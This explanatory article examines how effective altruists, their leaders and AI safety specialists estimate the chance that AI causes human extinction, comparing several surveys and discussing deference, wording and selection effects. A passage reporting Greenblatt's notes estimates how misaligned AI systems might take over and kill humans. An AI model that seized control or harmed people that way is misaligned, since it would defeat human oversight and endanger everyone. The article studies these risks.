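# How likely effective altruists think AI is to cause human extinction, and how far their estimates rest on experts

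## What do these surveys ask, and whom do they ask?

Effective altruism is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and time, and then to do it. It took shape in Oxford, where Toby Ord, William MacAskill and Bernadette Young launched Giving What We Can in November 2009. Its members give a large part of their income to effective charities. The name "effective altruism" dates from 2011, according to *History of effective altruism*, an article on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. Early effective altruists favoured charities that hand out malaria nets or treat parasitic worms.

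AI was an early concern among effective altruists, and its prominence grew slowly. In the first survey of the movement, in 2014, 71% of respondents supported work on global poverty, while 54% chose at least one of "far future", "AI risk" and "x-risk" (short for existential risk). The same year, the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book that drew many effective altruists towards AI safety. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder close to the movement, published a report on potential risks from advanced AI in 2015. By 2022, about a third of effective altruist funding went to existential risk and the long-term future.

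Effective altruists argue for the shift using their usual test of a cause, which is how large, solvable and neglected the problem is. *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, compares a few thousand researchers working on AI alignment (the problem of keeping AI systems to human values) with hundreds of thousands or more who work to make AI more powerful. It adds that losing control of AI would affect all future generations as well as this one. Even a small probability of that can justify a great deal of work, so an effective altruist may spend a career on AI risk while thinking extinction unlikely.

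Press accounts tend to omit that possibility. In *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, Forlini (2026) describes Trump administration officials attacking the movement, and writes that its adherents believe AI carries "a high risk of ending humanity". That description doesn't specify how high they think the risk is, or which adherents believe this.

Surveys usually ask people for a credence, which is the probability a person gives to a claim. Someone whose credence in extinction from AI is 10% is about as confident of it as of drawing the only red ball from a bag of ten. Weather forecasters' probabilities can be checked against how often it rains. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 40% of the days for which she said 40%. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, notes that this check doesn't work for events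 that happen only once. Human extinction is such an event. Some researchers turn instead to superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-run forecasts on world events, although they earned that record on other questions.

### Which outcome, by when, from what cause

Extinction means the death of all humans. An existential catastrophe is extinction or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth, such as a world dictatorship that never ends. Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. In an AI takeover, AI systems seize control from humans, whether or not humans then die out. These outcomes overlap but are not the same. For example, terrorists could use AI to design a plague that causes extinction without an AI takeover. Someone who thinks AI systems might govern well could expect a takeover but not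 an existential catastrophe.

Surveys often combine several of these outcomes in one question. In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leading figures in the field, asked attendees for a single probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The question was not limited to AI, so extinction from nuclear war would also count. One respondent put extinction alone below 10% but thought disempowerment was a significant possibility, though perhaps not a bad one. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if no humans like today's were around.

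Writers do the same thing outside surveys. Dung, in *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, gives extinction as an example of permanent disempowerment, so a reader can accept the paper's conclusion without having a view on whether everyone dies. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes the researcher, Paul Christiano, on a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control", although the headline refers to extinction.

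The questions also set different time limits, such as "by 2100", "within 50 years" or "ever". A consistent person's estimate can't fall when the period gets longer, or when the question changes from extinction caused by AI to extinction from any cause. Estimates will normally be higher if respondents are told to assume that nobody does any more safety work, because a plain forecast already allows for whatever people will do once they see the danger. Two people who agree about everything could give 10% and 30% because they were asked different versions of the question.

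### One person, 35% or 9%

In an exchange under the published summit results, a reader asked Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, for his probability of human extinction in the next ten years. Shlegeris instead gave his probability of AI takeover in that time, about 35%. He mostly agreed with his colleague Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen next. Greenblatt guesses, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, that literal extinction is around 25% likely if misaligned AI systems take over. Multiplying the two gives 0.35 × 0.25 = 0.0875, or about 9%. Shlegeris could therefore honestly answer 35% to a survey that asks about takeover and 9% to one that asks about extinction.

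Greenblatt's 9% is the chance of a takeover in the next decade that causes human extinction within 300 years of the takeover. The chance that everyone is dead by the end of the decade may be much lower. He excludes cases where humans make an informed choice to stop existing, and he doesn't count people as dead if they agree to have their minds uploaded to computers.

Greenblatt reaches his 25% in steps. He thinks AI systems that held all the power and had no motive to keep humans alive would kill everyone, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. But sparing humans would likely take less than a billionth of the resources those systems would eventually control, so a slight preference for human survival might be enough. He puts the chance that the systems have at least a slight motive to spare humans at perhaps 85%, and the chance that they have one and it is enough at around 70%.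 After some adjustments, he arrives at 15% for extinction through industrial expansion. He adds about 4% for AI systems that actively want people dead and about 5% for killing during the takeover. He also expects around half of the people now alive to die, on average across the possible outcomes. Someone who trusted both men would therefore put their own chance of being killed at about 17%.

Greenblatt describes his notes as low-effort and very speculative, and others reject the step from takeover to probable survival. *But why would the AI kill us?* defends the view that an AI completely indifferent to humanity would destroy all sentient life that began on Earth. One reader of Greenblatt's notes put the chance that AI systems would care even slightly whether humans live at no more than 10–15%. Combining that with Shlegeris's 35% chance of takeover gives a roughly 30% chance of extinction.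 Greenblatt thinks survivors would be disempowered and the future would probably be much less good, so on his view the chance of existential catastrophe would be close to the full 35%. We can infer little about extinction from a takeover estimate without knowing what the person who gave it expects to happen afterwards.

### Four groups

The people who answer such questions fall into four overlapping groups. The first is the general membership of effective altruism, which has no clear boundary. *Effective altruism in depth* includes anyone who applies the movement's principles, for a total of tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries. According to the EA Forum history, the researcher David Moss estimated in 2019 that there were 2,315 highly engaged effective altruists and between 4,700 and 10,000 people in the community overall. Growth may explain some of the difference between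 his overall estimate and the larger total. A survey of members includes only those who see it and choose to complete it, and 813 did so in 2014.

The movement's leaders run or fund its organisations, and some of them meet at the Meta Coordination Forum. MacAskill (2025) adapted *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* from a memo written for that meeting. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do.) He disagrees with those who want effective altruism to return to global health and animal welfare, and argues that it should make the transition to a world with AGI its mission.

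AI safety specialists work to reduce risks from advanced AI. Many came to this work through effective altruism, and *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* argues that the overlapping communities around effective altruism and existential risk have merged into one, with its own web forums, career advice and forecasting. However, *The soul of EA is in trouble* describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now identify solely as working on AI safety. These people may drop out of surveys of effective altruists but stay in surveys of specialists. If the most worried people are the ones who leave, the average estimate of extinction risk among effective altruists falls without anyone changing their mind.

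AI researchers publish in machine learning and AI generally, and most do not work on catastrophic risk. They are included because they publish, whatever they think about the danger. Specialists in that risk mostly took up their work because they already thought the danger was serious, so a high average estimate among them is partly a selection effect. A selection effect is a distortion that arises when organisers choose respondents, or respondents select themselves, partly for what they believe.

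The February 2026 summit survey had 59 respondents, a mix of leaders and specialists. A commenter objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a certain set of ideas, given them memos by leading proponents of those ideas, and then polled them. Someone on the organisers' side granted that the guest list leaned this way, as one would expect at an event about existential risk, but doubted that the memos had much effect, since many attendees had probably answered before reading them. Even so, the survey can show only what this circle thinks, not what effective altruists in general think.

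### Where a credence comes from

Two people can give the same estimate even if one has worked through the arguments and the other has heard that clever people are worried. The second person is relying on testimony, which means treating what other people say they believe as evidence. Effective altruists have reason to take testimony seriously. Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, who use AI safety as one of their three cases, argue that claims to technical and scientific expertise are central to how the movement understands and justifies its giving.

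Effective altruists distinguish a person's independent impression, the credence she would hold from the arguments alone, from her all-things-considered view, which also takes other people's beliefs into account. EA Forum's *Independent impression* traces the first idea to a 2008 blog comment by Rolf Nelson, who wanted a term for it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known voices on AI risk, suggested the phrase.

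*EA Concepts* gives an example of what goes wrong when people confuse their own impressions with views they have adjusted for other people's opinions. Aaron thinks there is a 60% chance of rain and tells Max, whose own impression is 80%. Max averages the two and moves to 70%. Aaron then asks Max for his view, hears 70%, which already includes Aaron's own estimate, and averages again to reach 65%. If Max had given his original 80%, Aaron would have reached 70% too.

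The error compounds with more people. Gregory Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, imagines Adam at 80% and Beatrice and Charlie each at 40%. Beatrice averages her view with Adam's and announces 60%. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and gets 60%. This is higher than the 53% average of their three original impressions because Charlie has counted Adam's one and a half times.

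In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Sam Clarke worried that people were treating each other's forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive as independent, when they all went back to the same ten people or so. Clarke thought the problem probably extended to estimates of AI catastrophe, and launched a survey to find out whom people defer to.

"Defer" needs care, because philosophers and effective altruists use it differently. In formal epistemology, the mathematical study of rational belief, to defer usually means to take on the expert's probability as one's own. Roussos writes the standard rule as

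P(H | the expert's credence in H is *x*) = *x*

In the strict sense, deferring to someone means adopting their estimate, whatever you believed before. The EA Forum's *Epistemic deference* defines it more loosely as any updating on what others appear to believe, even if you ignore their reasons or find them unpersuasive. Suppose an effective altruist's independent impression is that AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction, and a specialist she trusts says 35%. She defers in the strict sense only if she moves to 35%, but moving to 8% is enough in the looser sense. Effective altruists who say in a survey that they defer to somebody normally mean the looser sense, so you can't tell from that answer alone how much of their final estimate is their own.

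The strict sense also has a problem when experts doubt themselves. Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deference Done Better* that the most popular formal principles become inconsistent when an expert isn't certain of deserving deference. People who publish estimates of AI risk often have such doubts, as Greenblatt's warnings about his own notes suggest.

Clarke does not count it as deference when someone changes her mind because she finds an argument convincing. That definition seems right, but a commenter doubted that people can tell whether they are deferring. Someone who hears a forecast along with some technical reasons may believe she is weighing the reasons when she is really trusting the speaker. The speaker may also have left out the counterarguments.

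### Median, mean and spread

When a survey asks for the probability of a disaster, the summary figure depends heavily on whether it is a median or a mean. If five people answer 2%, 5%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median (the middle answer in order) is 5%, while the mean (the total divided by five) is 22.4%. If the last person had said 20%, the median would still be 5%, but the mean would drop to 8.4%. Answers to surveys on AI risk often follow this pattern, with most fairly low and a few close to certainty. At the February 2026 summit, the median was 25% and the mean 34%.

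The median is the estimate of the person in the middle. Each estimate affects the mean in proportion to its size, so the mean depends heavily on the very worried and barely reflects disagreement among the unworried. If the lowest of the five estimates had been one in a million instead of 2%, the mean would have fallen by less than half a percentage point.

Neither figure measures how far apart the answers are. Researchers report this spread as the range from lowest to highest, the standard deviation (roughly, a typical distance from the mean) or the range of the middle half of the answers. For the five people above, the answers range from 2% to 90%, but the middle half range only from 5% to 10%.

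## What probabilities have effective altruists given?

Nobody seems to have published a survey of effective altruists in general on how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The figures people cite come from one small poll on the EA Forum and four surveys of people concerned with catastrophic risk, most of whom were AI safety specialists at organisations close to the movement. Only the oldest survey, from 2008, had a question about extinction caused by AI. All the others used a broader outcome that includes futures where most people survive.

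| Survey | Who answered | Outcome | Median | Mean | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit on Existential Security, February 2026 | 59 attendees who agreed to publication | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% | Middle half 14–50%, range 5–95% |
| EA Forum poll on AGI "doom" | 12 readers | Mass loss of life, if AGI arrives | 15% | – | – |
| Rob Bensinger, May 2021 | 44 of about 117 (38%) | Future drastically worse because of too little technical safety research | 20% | 30% | Answers include 2% and 98% |
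| Same survey | Same people | Future drastically worse because AI systems don't do what their deployers intended | 30% | 40% | Answers include 2% and 96% |
| Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, August 2020 | 75 of 135 (56%) | Existential catastrophe due to AI, at any time | 10% | 23% | Range 0.1–100% |
| Same survey | Same people | The same, within 50 years | 5% | 12% | – |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Conference, July 2008 | Participants, number not reported | Human extinction by superintelligent AI before 2100 | 5% | – | – |

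The medians are higher in 2026 than in 2008, but that doesn't show that anyone became more worried, because different people answered different questions. The 2020 question was about catastrophes due to AI, with no deadline, while the 2026 question was about extinction or disempowerment from any cause by 2100.

### The summit of February 2026

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the summit as well as the movement's main conferences. The organisers asked attendees for their estimates before the 2026 summit.

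The answers had a standard deviation of 24 percentage points. The lowest was 5%, and more people answered in the twenties than in any other ten-point band. A second cluster gave 50% or more, including nine people who gave at least 70%.

Some of the risk respondents had in mind was only loosely connected with AI. One thought full extinction "fairly hard" to bring about and worried mostly about the knock-on effects of new technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilisation.

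Disempowerment was hard to define too. One respondent wondered how much control most people have over their own time even today. And 43 of the 59 wanted more work on the danger that a group of humans will use AI to seize power, for example by setting up a permanent authoritarian state. It's unclear whether such a state would count as "human disempowerment", since some humans would still be in charge. Respondents who thought it would had reason to give a higher probability.

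The organisers didn't ask people for a separate probability of extinction, although one volunteered a figure below 10%. For a rough idea, suppose someone gives the median answer of 25% and is thinking only of AI takeover. Her probability of extinction is about 6% if she accepts Greenblatt's guess that a takeover leads to extinction about a quarter of the time, and close to 25% if she thinks that AI systems in control would almost certainly kill everyone.

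The organisers also asked when AGI would arrive, defining it as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of this by 2033. People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher estimates of risk, but the correlation was weak, at −0.25. Differences over timing can therefore account for only around 6% of the variation in the risk estimates (the square of the correlation). Most of the disagreement must have had other sources, such as differing views on how hard it will be to control AI systems.

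### The dispute over the guest list

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, was the commenter who objected to the guest list and the memos. He described the guests as "heavily selected" for the views common around effective altruism and two of its hubs, Constellation in Berkeley and Trajan House in Oxford. He guessed that this cluster represents perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety, and he worried that the results would look like a consensus among the field's leaders.

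The organiser who replied defended the memos, pointing out that attendees' votes soon decided their ranking and that some of the memos recommended at the start did less well. The organiser had run the survey partly because people disagreed about how the field was using its resources, and came away thinking that the leaders held a wide range of views.

Kulveit's complaint about the memos has little bearing on the 25% figure. Those memos argued for more work on AI-enabled takeovers by humans, so they should mainly have affected what attendees wanted to fund. Answers also ranged from 5% to 95%, which makes it unlikely that attendees had talked each other into one estimate.

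His point about invitations is more serious, and the organisers had warned of a selection effect when they published the results. Another commenter added that people who think AGI is far away have less reason to become AI safety leaders. Those who worry about the present harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists, and would be unlikely to attend a summit on existential security.

It's less clear how the median would change if the organisers invited a wider range of people who do worry about existential risk. A third commenter listed five groups outside Kulveit's cluster: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, co-founded by Yudkowsky), Pause AI campaigners, academic machine learning researchers, people who study how AI systems and institutions interact, and staff at the AI company Anthropic. An attendee thought about half of these were decently represented. Judging by what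 MIRI staff said in 2021, more guests from there would almost certainly have raised the average, though more academics might well have lowered it.

The same commenter also worried that the summit was too large, because only a few people in each group do the original thinking and the survey averaged their answers with those of people who have much less claim to be leaders. The others may have taken their estimates partly from those few, and the organisers didn't ask whether people were giving an independent impression or an all-things-considered view. The 59 answers may therefore reflect far fewer than 59 separate judgements.

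### An early figure for extinction

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) reports an informal survey taken at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. The conference predates effective altruism but is part of its history, because effective altruists later took up much of its subject matter, along with Bostrom's ideas about it.

Participants gave their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median for human extinction by superintelligent AI was 5%. It was also 5% for weapons made by molecular nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of single molecules), 2% for engineered pandemics, and 1% for nuclear war. The median for extinction from all causes was 19%.

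Participants also estimated the chance that each danger would kill at least a billion people. The median was 10% for engineered pandemics, five times the median for extinction, and 5% for AI, the same as for extinction. Many participants seem to have thought that an AI able to kill a billion people would go on to kill everyone. This inference is weak, because the median answers to two questions can come from different people.

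Sandberg and Bostrom advise readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero. If so, the true medians were lower. They don't report how many people took part.

### Two surveys of specialists

In August 2020 Alexis Carlier, Jonas Schuett and Sam Clarke, who later launched the survey on deference, sent a questionnaire to 135 AI safety and governance researchers. Most worked at organisations such as MIRI, Open Philanthropy and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed. Seventy-five replied. The team published only a short account of which kinds of catastrophe the researchers found most likely. In 2021 one of the team posted the researchers' overall probabilities in a comment on Bensinger's results.

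The researchers' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI was 10%, and the mean was 23%. According to *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, individual answers ranged from 0.1% to 100%. The researchers weren't confident in their views about the different kinds of catastrophe. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (answers chosen at random) to 6 (as certain as they would be about the odds of a fair die).

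Clarke and his colleagues also asked how high the risk would be if effective altruists, rationalists and longtermists (people who give great moral weight to the far future) did no further work on AI safety and governance. The median estimate rose to 25%. If these figures are right, the work of these groups will prevent more than half of the risk. Many of the people who gave the estimates belong to these groups, so they have an obvious motive to believe that their work matters this much.

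The definition covered any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A war between states could qualify if it would not have happened without AI. A future in which humanity survives but uses AI so badly that it falls far short of its potential could also qualify.

*Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* loses this breadth when it concludes that people in the field mostly give about a 10% chance that unaligned AI will cause human extinction. The researchers were asked a different question. When asked to suppose that a catastrophe due to AI had happened, the median respondent gave only a 50% chance to the three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. That would put the chance of a catastrophe from those scenarios at about 5%, and humans survive in some of them. The calculation is crude because it multiplies two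 medians, but it suggests that the typical researcher's credence in extinction by unaligned AI was well below 10%.

In May 2021, Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, sent his survey to about 117 people who researched long-term questions about AI. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, Open Philanthropy, the Future of Humanity Institute or the Center for Human-Compatible AI, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four replied.

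He asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of each of two causes. For "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", the median answer was 20% and the mean 30%. For AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended, the median was 30% and the mean 40%.

The numbers surprised one EA Forum reader who kept a database of published estimates. He had predicted a median of 6% for the question on safety research, and his own all-things-considered view was about 4%. He found it "a bit weird" to be so far below people he expected to know much more about the danger than he did. He said this was partly because he also deferred to people who didn't specialise in AI, and partly because he expected the survey to give MIRI's staff too much weight.

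### Why the specialists' answers differ

Bensinger's results are higher than those of Clarke's team, though they should have been lower. Both of his questions named a particular cause, while Clarke's team also counted war, deliberate misuse and every other cause. A narrower outcome can't be more likely than a broader one that contains it. The mean for Bensinger's question about deployers' intentions was 40%, against 23% for the broader outcome.

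The 17-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the answers in both surveys were as spread out as those at the 2026 summit, random samples of 44 and 75 people from the same population would typically differ by about 5 points, though neither survey's sample was random.

One possible explanation for the gap is that Bensinger's sample included a larger share of MIRI staff. Of the 27 people who told Bensinger where they worked, five named MIRI, and their mean answer to the question about intentions was 80%. In the 2020 survey, only one of the 43 people who named an employer named MIRI. Removing those five from Bensinger's sample lowers the mean from 40% to about 35%, which closes less than a third of the gap.

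Some of the 17 people who left their affiliation blank may also have worked at MIRI, since their mean was high, at 45%. Bensinger had written to 17 people at MIRI, so as many as 12 of the blank responses could have come from there. If we exclude all 17 as well, we are left with 22 people who named another employer. Their mean was 28%, close to the earlier survey's 23%, but their median was 26%, compared with 10% in the earlier survey. Responses from MIRI staff could therefore explain most of the difference between the means, but not the difference between the medians.

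The other differences between the two mailing lists explain little of the gap between their results. Bensinger included OpenAI and Clarke's team didn't, but the mean among OpenAI staff was only 21%, which lowered his result. Clarke's team wrote to more groups for which advanced AI wasn't the top priority, which may have lowered theirs. Bensinger also had a lower response rate, 38% against 56%, and the people who didn't reply may have been less worried, but nobody knows whether they were.

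The wording probably explains part of the difference between the surveys. "Drastically less than it could have been" sounds milder than "existential catastrophe", although the two phrases were meant to cover much the same thing. One of Bensinger's respondents complained that the first phrase could describe a wonderful future that might have been even better. Another gave 50% to the question about intentions, but said that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was more like 15%. Some people in the 2020 survey may have taken "existential catastrophe" to mean extinction, and so given estimates that were too low.

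Even experts disagreed about how much loss counts as an existential catastrophe. Bensinger thought losing 10% of the future's potential would be enough, while Ord's definition requires losing most of it. Still, misreadings would have to be very common to explain the whole 17-point gap. One person changing their answer from 50% to 15% would lower the mean of 44 answers by less than one point, so it would take about 21 such people to close the gap.

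Bensinger also pointed out that he let people write any number, while Clarke's team gave them a list of 33 options. The list began at 0.0001%, and its middle option was 20%. Fourteen options were below 10% and two were above 90%. Someone unsure what to say might take the middle option as a sensible answer, or infer that small numbers were normal. Bensinger doubted that putting the low numbers first had a large effect, but he thought the choice of options mattered. Unlike MIRI, the choice of options could help to explain the difference in medians.

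Bensinger himself may also have influenced the answers. He warned that respondents might have known he rated the risk highly, or might have followed the forum argument that led to the survey. They might have adjusted their answers to suit him, or used his numbers as a starting point. He removed names before publishing the answers, so at least some respondents had given him their names.

There is some evidence against a strong effect of this kind. In the forum argument, Bensinger had repeated his old prediction that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would give more than 10% to a claim close to his question on safety research. When he counted the safety and strategy researchers from those organisations, only 11 of 19 (58%) did. If they had been eager to agree with him, the share should have been closer to 80%. A smaller effect is still possible, because we don't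 know what the same people would have told somebody else.

Another suggestion was that people give lower figures in public for fear of looking like cranks. One researcher remembered feeling awkward about answering 65% to a question in the 2020 survey, because he expected reputable effective altruists to say 10%, but he gave his real figure anyway. This fear might explain why Bensinger's results were higher than most estimates individuals had published under their own names. It doesn't explain the gap between the two surveys, since Clarke's team didn't publish names either.

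The best guess is that the results differ because of a mixture of MIRI's presence, the phrasing, the list of options and perhaps Bensinger's known views. To separate these effects, someone would have had to ask the same people both sets of questions, or assign the versions at random.

### Polls of forum readers

The EA Forum poll comes closer to showing what ordinary effective altruists think, since any reader could take part. Readers first chose the mildest outcome they would call AGI "doom", from a scale that ran from mass suffering and extinction to a world where everyone is much better off but inequality has grown. Then they gave their probability of doom, assuming AGI arrives.

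Twelve people gave a probability that AGI would lead to mass loss of life, with a median of 15%. The median for disempowerment without mass loss of life was also 15%, but only five to seven people answered that question. Around 80% of the 21 people who answered the question about definitions did not count disempowerment as doom, so the author concluded that the median probability of doom was also 15%. The scale included a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so this figure is not a probability of extinction.

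A person's probability of doom can depend heavily on how doom is defined. One participant gave a 15% chance of mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without mass loss of life, so his probability of doom is 15% if disempowerment doesn't count and 75% if it does.

The author also asked at what probability of doom developing AGI would become unacceptable. The median answer was 1%, far below the risk respondents thought they faced. But with so few people, two or three more replies could have changed any of these medians. Some respondents probably came from LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI with many of the same readers, because the author had posted a link there.

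LessWrong's own reader surveys are much larger and include a question on whether respondents consider themselves effective altruists. The 2023 survey had 558 respondents. Of those who answered that question, 28% said yes and another 35% said "sorta". The 2024 survey had 279 respondents, and the shares were 26% and 31%.

These surveys include a question about global catastrophic risk, but the published summaries give no separate figures for AI or for effective altruists. The median answer among all readers was 65% in 2023 and 30% in 2024. The organiser labelled the 2024 question "fixed", so the drop may be due to a change in wording or format. He also released individual answers from people who agreed to it. Researchers could use these to compare effective altruists with other readers, but only on catastrophe in general.

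Larger surveys of effective altruists have asked about priorities rather than probabilities. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* covers about 250 people who spend more than five hours a week on one of the movement's causes. They rated how promising each cause was, and those ratings can't be converted into a probability of extinction.

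## How do ordinary members differ from leaders and specialists?

The best evidence on ordinary members comes from the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. Since 2015, respondents have rated causes on a five-point scale, from giving a cause no resources to making it "the top priority". The ratings show where respondents think the movement's money and people should go, but no published wave includes their estimates of how likely AI is to cause human extinction. The closest figure from ordinary members is still the median estimate of 12 forum readers in *Quick polls on AGI doom*.

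About 1,850 people rated causes in the 2024 wave. AI risk and global health tied for first place, with average ratings just below "near-top priority". Ballan reports in *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* that around 70% of respondents rated each as a top or near-top priority. For AI risk, 35% chose the top rating, compared with 30% for global health. Respondents could give that rating to several causes, so some people are in both groups.

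In 2015 global poverty had far more support than any other cause. Support for AI has risen steadily since then, and between 2022 and 2024 only AI and animal welfare gained support.

In the 2024 data, members' level of engagement predicted their priorities better than any other characteristic, such as age or gender. Respondents place themselves on a five-point scale of engagement, and Rethink Priorities counts the top two levels as highly engaged. Highly engaged members rate AI higher than the rest do, while less engaged members give more weight to global health and climate change. In 2022, 47% of highly engaged members gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, a group that includes AI, pandemics and nuclear war, compared with 26% of less engaged members.

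### Why a top priority isn't a high probability

The priority members give a cause depends not only on how likely they think extinction is, but also on how much good they think the work would do and whose interests they count. These figures therefore don't establish that engaged members think extinction more likely.

Suppose the best health charity saves a life for $5,000, so a billion dollars saves 200,000 people. Ann thinks AI has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people now alive, and that a billion dollars of safety work would remove a thousandth of that risk. On her figures, the safety work saves 160,000 people on average, slightly fewer than the health charity. But Ann also cares about all the people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. Counting them makes the safety work far more valuable, so she ranks AI first.

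Bashir's credence is 40%. He agrees with Ann about what the money would achieve, so by his figures it would save 3.2 million people, and he would rank AI first even if he cared only about people alive today. He and Ann both tick "top priority".

Chloe also puts the chance of extinction at 40%, but she thinks the problem is so hard that a billion dollars would remove only a hundred-thousandth of the risk, saving an expected 32,000 people. If she gives no weight to future generations, she will rank health first. Her estimate of the chance of extinction is twenty times Ann's, yet she gives AI a lower priority than Ann does.

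Real members do seem to differ in these ways. The 2022 respondents said how much they agreed with four ideas: that effects on the very long-term future matter most, that long shots with a large payoff are worth supporting, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds. Their answers accounted for about 30% of the variation in how strongly they favoured longtermist causes over causes that help people now. None of the four ideas is about how dangerous AI is. Ballan reports that in 2024, people who agreed more with each of these ideas tended to give AI a higher priority, while those who agreed more that the movement should defer to mainstream experts tended to give it a lower one.

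Highly engaged members were also more likely to accept the four ideas in 2022. So we should expect them to rate AI higher even if their estimates of the chance of extinction were the same as everyone else's.

One reader of the 2024 results doubted that members' concern about AI has much to do with the far future, since many effective altruists expect trouble from AI within ten years and would worry about it for their own sake. The survey team answered that members who rated AI highly wanted to give longtermist work almost twice as large a share of resources. That evidence is weakened by the category's label, "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", which someone who feared only for their own children could also have chosen.

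### A survey that placed AI lower

The survey of about 250 active effective altruists mentioned in the last section gave a different result. Respondents rated global health, animal welfare and work on choosing causes as more promising than AI risk, but predicted that the community as a whole would rate AI and existential risk highest. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that, on a five-point scale, respondents' own ratings of AI and existential risk averaged 3.84 and their predictions averaged 4.43. Most called AI "somewhat promising" and expected others to call it "very promising". AE Studio, a company that does alignment research, ran the survey in 2024. It recruited people through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and offered to donate $40 to charity for each eligible response.

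Similarly, only about a quarter agreed that longtermist causes should be the movement's primary focus, although respondents had predicted that more than 40% would.

Researchers at Rethink Priorities objected that AE Studio had overstated its case. They pointed to their own, much larger samples of more than 500 respondents who worked for effective altruist organisations and about 800 who worked directly on a cause. Both groups ranked AI and biosecurity highest. The researchers also thought "promising" was unclear, because a new and untested cause can be promising even if it should get less money than an established one. They admitted that this hardly explains the high rating for global health, which is among the movement's oldest causes.

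AE Studio replied that its minimum of five hours a week made its sample more active than the EA Survey's. Rethink Priorities answered that AI gets more support from active members however "active" is defined. AE Studio also argued that its question was different, because respondents can call every cause very promising but can't make every cause a top priority. EA Survey respondents can do so, however, and in 2019 about one in six of those who chose a top priority chose more than one. AE Studio eventually accepted that the EA Survey's larger sample and more precise questions were a better guide to action, and changed its heading from "lukewarm views about longtermism" to a statement that effective altruists are "not collectively aligned" about it.

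Another difference between the samples may matter more. AE Studio excluded technical alignment researchers from its survey of effective altruists and gave them a separate questionnaire, which about 125 completed. That removed many of the people most likely to rate AI highly, whereas Rethink Priorities' figures for active members include them. If all 125 had been in the main sample and had given AI the maximum of 5, the mean would have risen from 3.84 to about 4.2, most of the way to the prediction. This is only a rough upper limit, because some alignment researchers aren't effective altruists and the two groups may not have been sampled in their true proportions. But people asked about "the EA community as a whole" presumably had the alignment researchers in mind too.

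Even with that allowance, the respondents probably overestimated how keen their peers were on AI. The alignment researchers made a similar mistake. Most didn't expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues did. AE Studio suggests that effective altruists judge the community's opinion by what its big funders pay for. If so, a member who moves her own estimate towards what she thinks other effective altruists believe may be moving it towards a higher estimate than theirs.

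### What the leaders would fund

Leaders appear to favour AI more strongly, at least in 2023. Before that year's Meta Coordination Forum, 41 of 45 invited people filled in a survey, and 38 of them said how they would divide the movement's resources over the next five years. On average, they wanted 47% to go to reducing existential risk from AI, 14% to helping people in the near term, and 12% each to animals and pandemics. Their answers for AI varied widely, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points. The organisers warned that people had answered quickly and weren't experts in allocating resources. Many of the leaders also reported that their organisations' priorities partly followed Open Philanthropy's.

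A few months later, around 600 ordinary members answered a similar question in a supplement to the EA Survey. On average, they gave AI 23% and global health 30%. On these figures, the leaders wanted twice as large a share for AI as the members did.

The gap almost vanishes if we use the following year's leaders. In Rethink Priorities' *Meta Coordination Forum 2024 talent need survey*, 25 attendees gave AI an average of 26.8%, with answers from about 5% to 45%. The leaders are unlikely to have lost interest in AI so quickly. The 2024 question offered a longer list of causes, including community-building, which alone took 10%. It also asked about money, while the 2023 question covered all resources. And the organisers had chosen the 2024 guests with a particular focus on branding and funding decisions. Rethink Priorities notes that leaders in 2019 had given AI a share similar to the one in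 2024, so the 47% may be the outlier.

A fairer comparison uses the broad categories, which were much the same for leaders and members in 2024.

| Who answered in 2024 | Longtermist causes | People, near term | Animals, near term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less engaged members | 29.7% | 45.8% | – |
| All members in the EA Survey | 35.0% | 36.6% | 24.3% |
| Highly engaged members | 38.9% | 29.6% | 26.1% |
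| Meta Coordination Forum attendees | 45.2% | 22.6% | 23.8% |

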